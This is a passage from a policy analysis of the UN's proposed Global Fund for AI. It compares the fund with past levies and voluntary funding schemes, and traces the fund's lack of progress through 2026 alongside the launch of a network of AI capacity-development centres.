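Guterres says the technology contribution could draw inspiration from two existing schemes, Unitaid's airline ticket charge and the universal service funds that pay for telephone and internet access in unprofitable areas. Both schemes depend on compulsory payments, but he says his version would be a donation and not a tax.

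Unitaid, which finances treatment and testing for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, cannot charge airline passengers itself. Brookings' *Airline Solidarity Contribution* (2016) describes the charge as a domestic tax that each participating government sets and agrees to pass on to Unitaid. France introduced it in July 2006, at €1 to €40 a ticket. Governments finance universal service funds in a similar way, through a fee on telecoms companies' revenue. GISWatch adds that many of these funds have left money unspent or spent it badly.

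The ticket charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, the AI fund would need nearly eight years to collect $1 billion and 23 years to collect $3 billion. Early hopes for the charge were much higher. IPS News reported that 14 countries were due to adopt it and that the European Commission thought it could raise up to $10 billion a year if every country joined. According to Brookings, only eight countries had it in force by April 2007, and the seven besides France raised a combined €22 million or so a year.

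Schemes that relied on donations have done much worse.

| Scheme | Voluntary contribution | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| MassiveGood | Donations from travellers | Less than $300,000 over four years |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | 1% of technology contracts, paid by the winning supplier | $6.4 million in almost four years |
| Cali Fund | 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue from companies that use genetic data | $7,085 by October 2026 |

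MassiveGood is a close comparison because it asked travellers to support the same causes as the ticket tax. Carnegie Council's *Micro-Donations Can Make a Massive Difference in Global Health* reports that its organisers expected to raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But they spent nearly $20 million before winding down the campaign in 2012, according to KFF's *Campaign To Elicit Donations For Health Projects From Airline Travelers Winds Down*.

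At a UN summit in 2005, governments welcomed the Digital Solidarity Fund as "an innovative financial mechanism of a voluntary nature", much the same language as the Compact's request for "innovative voluntary financing options". The fund closed in January 2009. In *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*, Kapya and Jaston (2017) attribute its collapse mainly to a lack of money, and partly to the non-binding contributions and the failure to win over most rich countries.

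The Cali Fund, which governments agreed to create at a biodiversity summit in 2024, is the most recent test of the UN multi-partner trust fund model, which Guterres wants to use for the AI fund. Governments hoped it would raise billions of dollars for nature, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). In terms of the five-step test, the Cali Fund is set up but hardly funded. By the end of 2025, a single company had paid in $1,000, from which the administrator took a $10 fee, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026).

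There are reasons to expect an AI contribution to do better than the Cali Fund. The proposed rate is 0.01% to 0.05% of revenue, compared with the Cali Fund's 0.1%. Companies that joined a consortium together would also have less reason to fear that their rivals would refuse to pay. Guterres argues that countries with a minimum of AI capacity will become new markets, but this is a weak reason for any one company to contribute voluntarily, because it could sell in those markets either way.

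Governments could follow the Unitaid example more closely by taxing technology transactions at home and passing the money to the fund. Governments would join voluntarily, but companies would have to pay the tax. The fund would still depend on governments keeping their promise to pass the money on. Unitaid once described the French airline ticket charge as "a predictable and robust source of revenue". France still collects the charge, at higher rates, but *Aeronautical taxes* (2019), a page that the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) updated in April 2026, lists the recipients as a domestic transport agency and the state budget. France can still pay for aid from its general budget, but revenue from the charge is no longer reserved for it.

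### The case for pooling money

A Global Fund for AI would add to the number of AI funds. The UN Secretary-General warns that as these funds multiply, they may duplicate each other's administration and expertise, compete with one another and finance pilot projects that never grow.

The best argument for the fund is that it can give priority to countries with the greatest need, whereas donors who choose countries one at a time can all overlook the same small state. Recipients might also deal with one application process instead of several. The Advisory Body examined existing UN funds and found that they had little expertise in AI and could not always pay governments directly.

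Pooling can also cut costs, since several small countries could share a computing centre that none of them could fully use alone. Participants in the discussions behind ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) argued for such shared infrastructure. WATHI's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries (LMICs)* (2025), a policy brief for the G20, calls for a global financing mechanism that would count gifts of computing power and expertise as capital. That would encourage companies to give in kind, but someone would have to value the gifts. A supplier that valued its spare computing time at list price could greatly overstate its contribution.

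The coordination platform could deal with much of the duplication at little cost and without a new fund, but it could not make donors pay for the countries they had left out. To help those countries, the fund would have to attract money they would not otherwise have received. If donors merely moved existing aid budgets into it, some of the 48 states might gain, but at the expense of other poor countries.

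## What exists of the fund and the network of centres

Governments asked for the financing report so that the General Assembly could consider it during the session that closed in September 2025. Guterres submitted it about two months before the session ended. The UN tracking page gives the status as "Completed", but this does not mean that any government took a position on the fund.

The Assembly had another opportunity to create a fund in December 2025, when it adopted the outcome of the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The outcome tasked UN agencies with mapping their AI capacity-building, but it evidently did not create a fund, because Guterres was still calling for one two months later. The Assembly appears to have taken no decision on his options since then. The best evidence of this is how he and his staff continued to describe the fund.

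### The Secretary-General's appeals

At the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, Guterres said he would "soon begin consultations" with governments and potential funders about establishing a fund, according to the UN's transcript. He did not mention a sum.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Guterres said, "Our target is 3 billion US dollars" (UN India, 2026). This is the top of the range in the financing report. He added that it was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion. He did not name a company that had offered to contribute. The headline of UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) is accurate, but readers could easily mistake the figure for money that donors have promised.

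UN India also wrote that Guterres made the appeal "encouraged by the General Assembly". The phrase is fair if it refers to the Compact's general support for more investment in AI capacity, but it does not mean that the Assembly told him to set up a fund or raise $3 billion.

In Shanghai on 17 July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Governments were therefore still waiting for a proposal they could act on, ten months after he promised consultations.

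By then some observers already counted the fund as a result. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists it, alongside the network of centres, among several initiatives that Guterres "announced" at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. But the fund was still an appeal, whereas the network had members who had signed a framework.

The fund was still described as a proposal on 23 November, when the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. A UN News story carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported that Guterres "has proposed" a fund. The summit's main request to governments was to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, including support for countries that could not apply it alone.

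The summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. This is more specific than a general call for investment because a donor could estimate the cost of a pool, but Xinhua does not report a sum, supplier or location.

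The fund's name has varied. In New York, Guterres called it the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development. It appears in UN accounts of the later events as the Global Fund on AI, the Global Fund for AI and the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. An institution with a founding document would normally have one name. None of these accounts identifies a donor, a host organisation or an administrator, so on the five-step test the fund has still only been named.

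Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and no successor has been chosen, so the next secretary-general's views on the fund cannot yet be reported. By 4 December the Security Council had held ten informal votes without agreeing on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had the support of 11 of the Council's 15 members, but two of the five countries with a veto opposed her. If the deadlock continues, a senior UN official may have to take over temporarily.

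The delay matters because the fund depends so heavily on Guterres. He carried out the Assembly's only known instruction on the subject when he submitted the financing report. The next Secretary-General could continue the consultations, but no known instruction would require it.

### What donors have given to related work

The UN already has a pooled fund for digital cooperation, although it is tiny by comparison. Donors had committed $8.6 million to the Digital Cooperation Fund by March 2026, according to its annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The 12 donors were nine governments, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and three philanthropic organisations, including the Gates Foundation. Their commitments ranged from just under $20,000 to $2 million, and most date from 2023 and 2024.

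Besides AI capacity, that money supports open-source software, cooperation among mayors, and safeguards for digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems. The fund's AI project kept experts and governments engaged during the negotiations on resolution 79/325. More recently, the fund has been seeking money to run the Scientific Panel and to bring people from developing countries to the Global Dialogue.

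The Digital Cooperation Fund's $8.6 million is about 0.3% of the $3 billion proposed for the new fund. The difference is not a shortfall, because the existing fund never set out to raise $3 billion and its donors were not responding to Guterres's appeal. A shortfall would be measurable only if the new fund had opened and donors had given less than the amount requested.

It would take 1,500 contributions as large as the biggest individual commitment to reach $3 billion. The donors do not include the United States, China or any technology company, although Guterres hopes technology companies will be a major source of money for the new fund. These absent donors might still pay for AI capacity, but the proposed fund could not rely on existing donors giving at their usual level.

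UN officials could start with a smaller AI capacity programme inside the Digital Cooperation Fund. According to the fund, its rules allow it to add areas of work "as new policy windows open and donor interest rises". The programme could pay for a few trial projects while governments decide whether they want a larger institution. It would not amount to the Global Fund for AI, and it would still need donors.

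### How the network came about

The network of centres got further than the fund, even though the Compact does not mention a network. In the financing report, Guterres called on countries to combine their expertise and resources for AI capacity-building. Work on the network had probably begun by then. *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a Chinese-language account by Fudan University, a founding member, describes nearly two years of preparation before the network's launch in July 2026, which would put the start at around the time governments adopted the Compact.

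Saudi Arabia and Kenya took the lead among governments. During a General Assembly session, they called on other countries to join, according to a UN adviser quoted in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), a record of a session at the New Delhi summit. Abdurrahman Habib, who runs a UNESCO-linked AI centre in Saudi Arabia, recalled that the first meeting "wasn't part of an official gathering".

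The two countries repeated their appeal at a meeting in Riyadh, where they and China, India, Kazakhstan, and Trinidad and Tobago committed to join through national centres. Representatives of the centres held their first in-person planning meeting in Chennai in November 2025, and six centres attended a workshop in Dakar. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, and the centres had agreed on a cooperation framework.

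The formal launch took place on 5 July 2026 at the World Trade Organization's building in Geneva, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the framework, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva*. Fudan University says that 19 countries and organisations have member institutions, and names 12 countries and the African Union among the signatories at the ceremony. Twelve days later, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres. These figures may all be correct, because a country can nominate a centre before the centre signs anything.

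On the five-step test, the network is set up but not mandated. ODET, a UN office, promoted it and has promised to support its main projects, but the General Assembly has not mandated it. Zawya's report on the Riyadh meeting calls the network "endorsed by the United Nations under the Global Digital Compact", which makes it sound more official than it is.

It is also separate from the AI network of the UN University, the UN's research and teaching institution. Members of one are not necessarily members of the other.

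### What members offer and who pays

Each centre lists the services it can provide on an "offer sheet" for others to see. The centres pool expertise, computing capacity, data sets, models and training programmes, according to *AI Capacity-Development*, a project page from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin and the network's first German member. HIIG describes the network as "self-governed".

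Most of the specific examples so far are training courses. The Saudi centre offers women a 26-hour online course that leads to a Microsoft certificate, with a target of 25,000 participants in three years. In the first year 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. Digital Watch's summary gives a completion rate of 89%, which cannot be the share of all who registered, since only about a fifth of them finished. Some of the others may still have been waiting to start. Kenya used the programme to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry.

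India offers about 10,000 fully funded places a year on nearly 400 courses, some of them about AI. The scheme has run since 1964 and has trained officials from 160 countries. Cisco, Oracle and the online WorldQuant University also said in Riyadh that they were ready to support training.

Members could have run these programmes without the network, so the programmes, though useful, do not show that it is working. The network adds something when a country finds help it would otherwise have missed, or when centres produce something together. Fudan University lists a joint curriculum and wider access to open computing and data as next steps. Members also plan a guide for countries that do not yet have a centre.

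Public accounts of the network do not describe a common budget. GIZ, the German government's development agency, is funding HIIG's participation as a pilot project from June 2026 to March 2027. HIIG plans to focus on sub-Saharan Africa, using webinars, guides and policy briefs to help civil society groups contribute to AI legislation. The city of Shanghai supports the Fudan centre. Other members may have different arrangements, but HIIG's ten-month grant limits what it can promise partners after March 2027.

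The result differs from the Advisory Body's proposal in several ways.

| | Advisory Body's proposal | Network launched in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Centres affiliated with the UN | Mainly universities, research centres and civil society groups |
| Management | Support from a dedicated UN AI office | Self-governed, with support from ODET |
| Money | A global fund would supply much of what the network provided | No common budget announced; members have their own funders |
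| Computing | Remote access under agreed rules | Members can share capacity; wider access is a plan |
| Training | Courses for officials, fellowships and trainers | Members' existing courses, with a joint curriculum planned |

Without a shared fund, it will probably be easier for the network to offer teaching than computing. A university can open an existing online course to foreign students at modest cost. Giving outside researchers regular use of its computers is harder, because outside users take processing time from its own staff and someone has to pay for the electricity.

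Teaching is still a real need, and the network could make up for some of the training missing from the UN agencies' own programmes.

The network's independence has advantages too. Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, Denmark's technology ambassador, said in New Delhi that the European Union would have taken much longer to build something similar. But without a neutral budget, members with more staff and money can have more influence. Fudan's centre led the work of planning the interim secretariat and drafting detailed rules. The Chinese government has offered to help the network expand, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). Nothing suggests that China controls the network, and India and Senegal also had leading roles. However, other governments will have less say over its direction if they leave the organisational work to a few members.

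### Should donors pay through the UN?

Many developing countries want firmer commitments than a list of offers. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, says in its *Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that sharing AI knowledge and technology "should be mandated" and combined with capacity-building and technical assistance. It also recommends open-source AI so that countries can adapt systems to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier.

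The argument for binding commitments is that capacity takes years to build. A government that expects three years of support can hire staff and plan a computing centre, which it cannot do with occasional free courses. But the South Centre is asking for much more than governments accepted in the Compact, where they called only for voluntary financing. The General Assembly cannot compel companies to hand over technology. To do that, governments would have to negotiate a treaty or pass national laws, and the countries where most AI companies are based would have to agree.

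China supports the network but has also promoted a separate intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China also has a national action plan for building AI capacity abroad, and published a progress report on it in October.

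Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, justified this work by saying that every country should have the basic ability to develop AI independently, in a way that suits its own conditions, and that China wanted to provide "international public goods" (Li and Xie, 2026, *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). He invited more countries to join the new organisation but did not mention the Global Fund for AI. His arguments would justify a UN fund equally well, but a separate organisation gives China more influence over the work and more credit for it.

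The United States has a different objection. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His objection was about who makes the rules, and a fund for computers and training need not make any. A large American contribution still looks unlikely in the near future, because the Trump administration has also cut its funding for the UN.

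Germany and Saudi Arabia have paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund while also supporting work through their own institutions. This suggests that some governments will put modest sums into a UN pool for specific purposes, but it is little guide to whether they would contribute hundreds of millions of dollars.

National programmes already exist, so India, for example, can add an AI course to a scheme it has run for decades without waiting for 193 governments to agree on a steering committee. This weakens the case for a new global fund that would mainly pay for training.

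The case is stronger for equipment and data in countries that attract few donors. A regional computing pool of the kind participants discussed in Bridgetown would cost far more than a course, and its users would need money for electricity, repairs and staff long after it opened. A few willing governments could build one without the Assembly, but those governments would decide which region got it.
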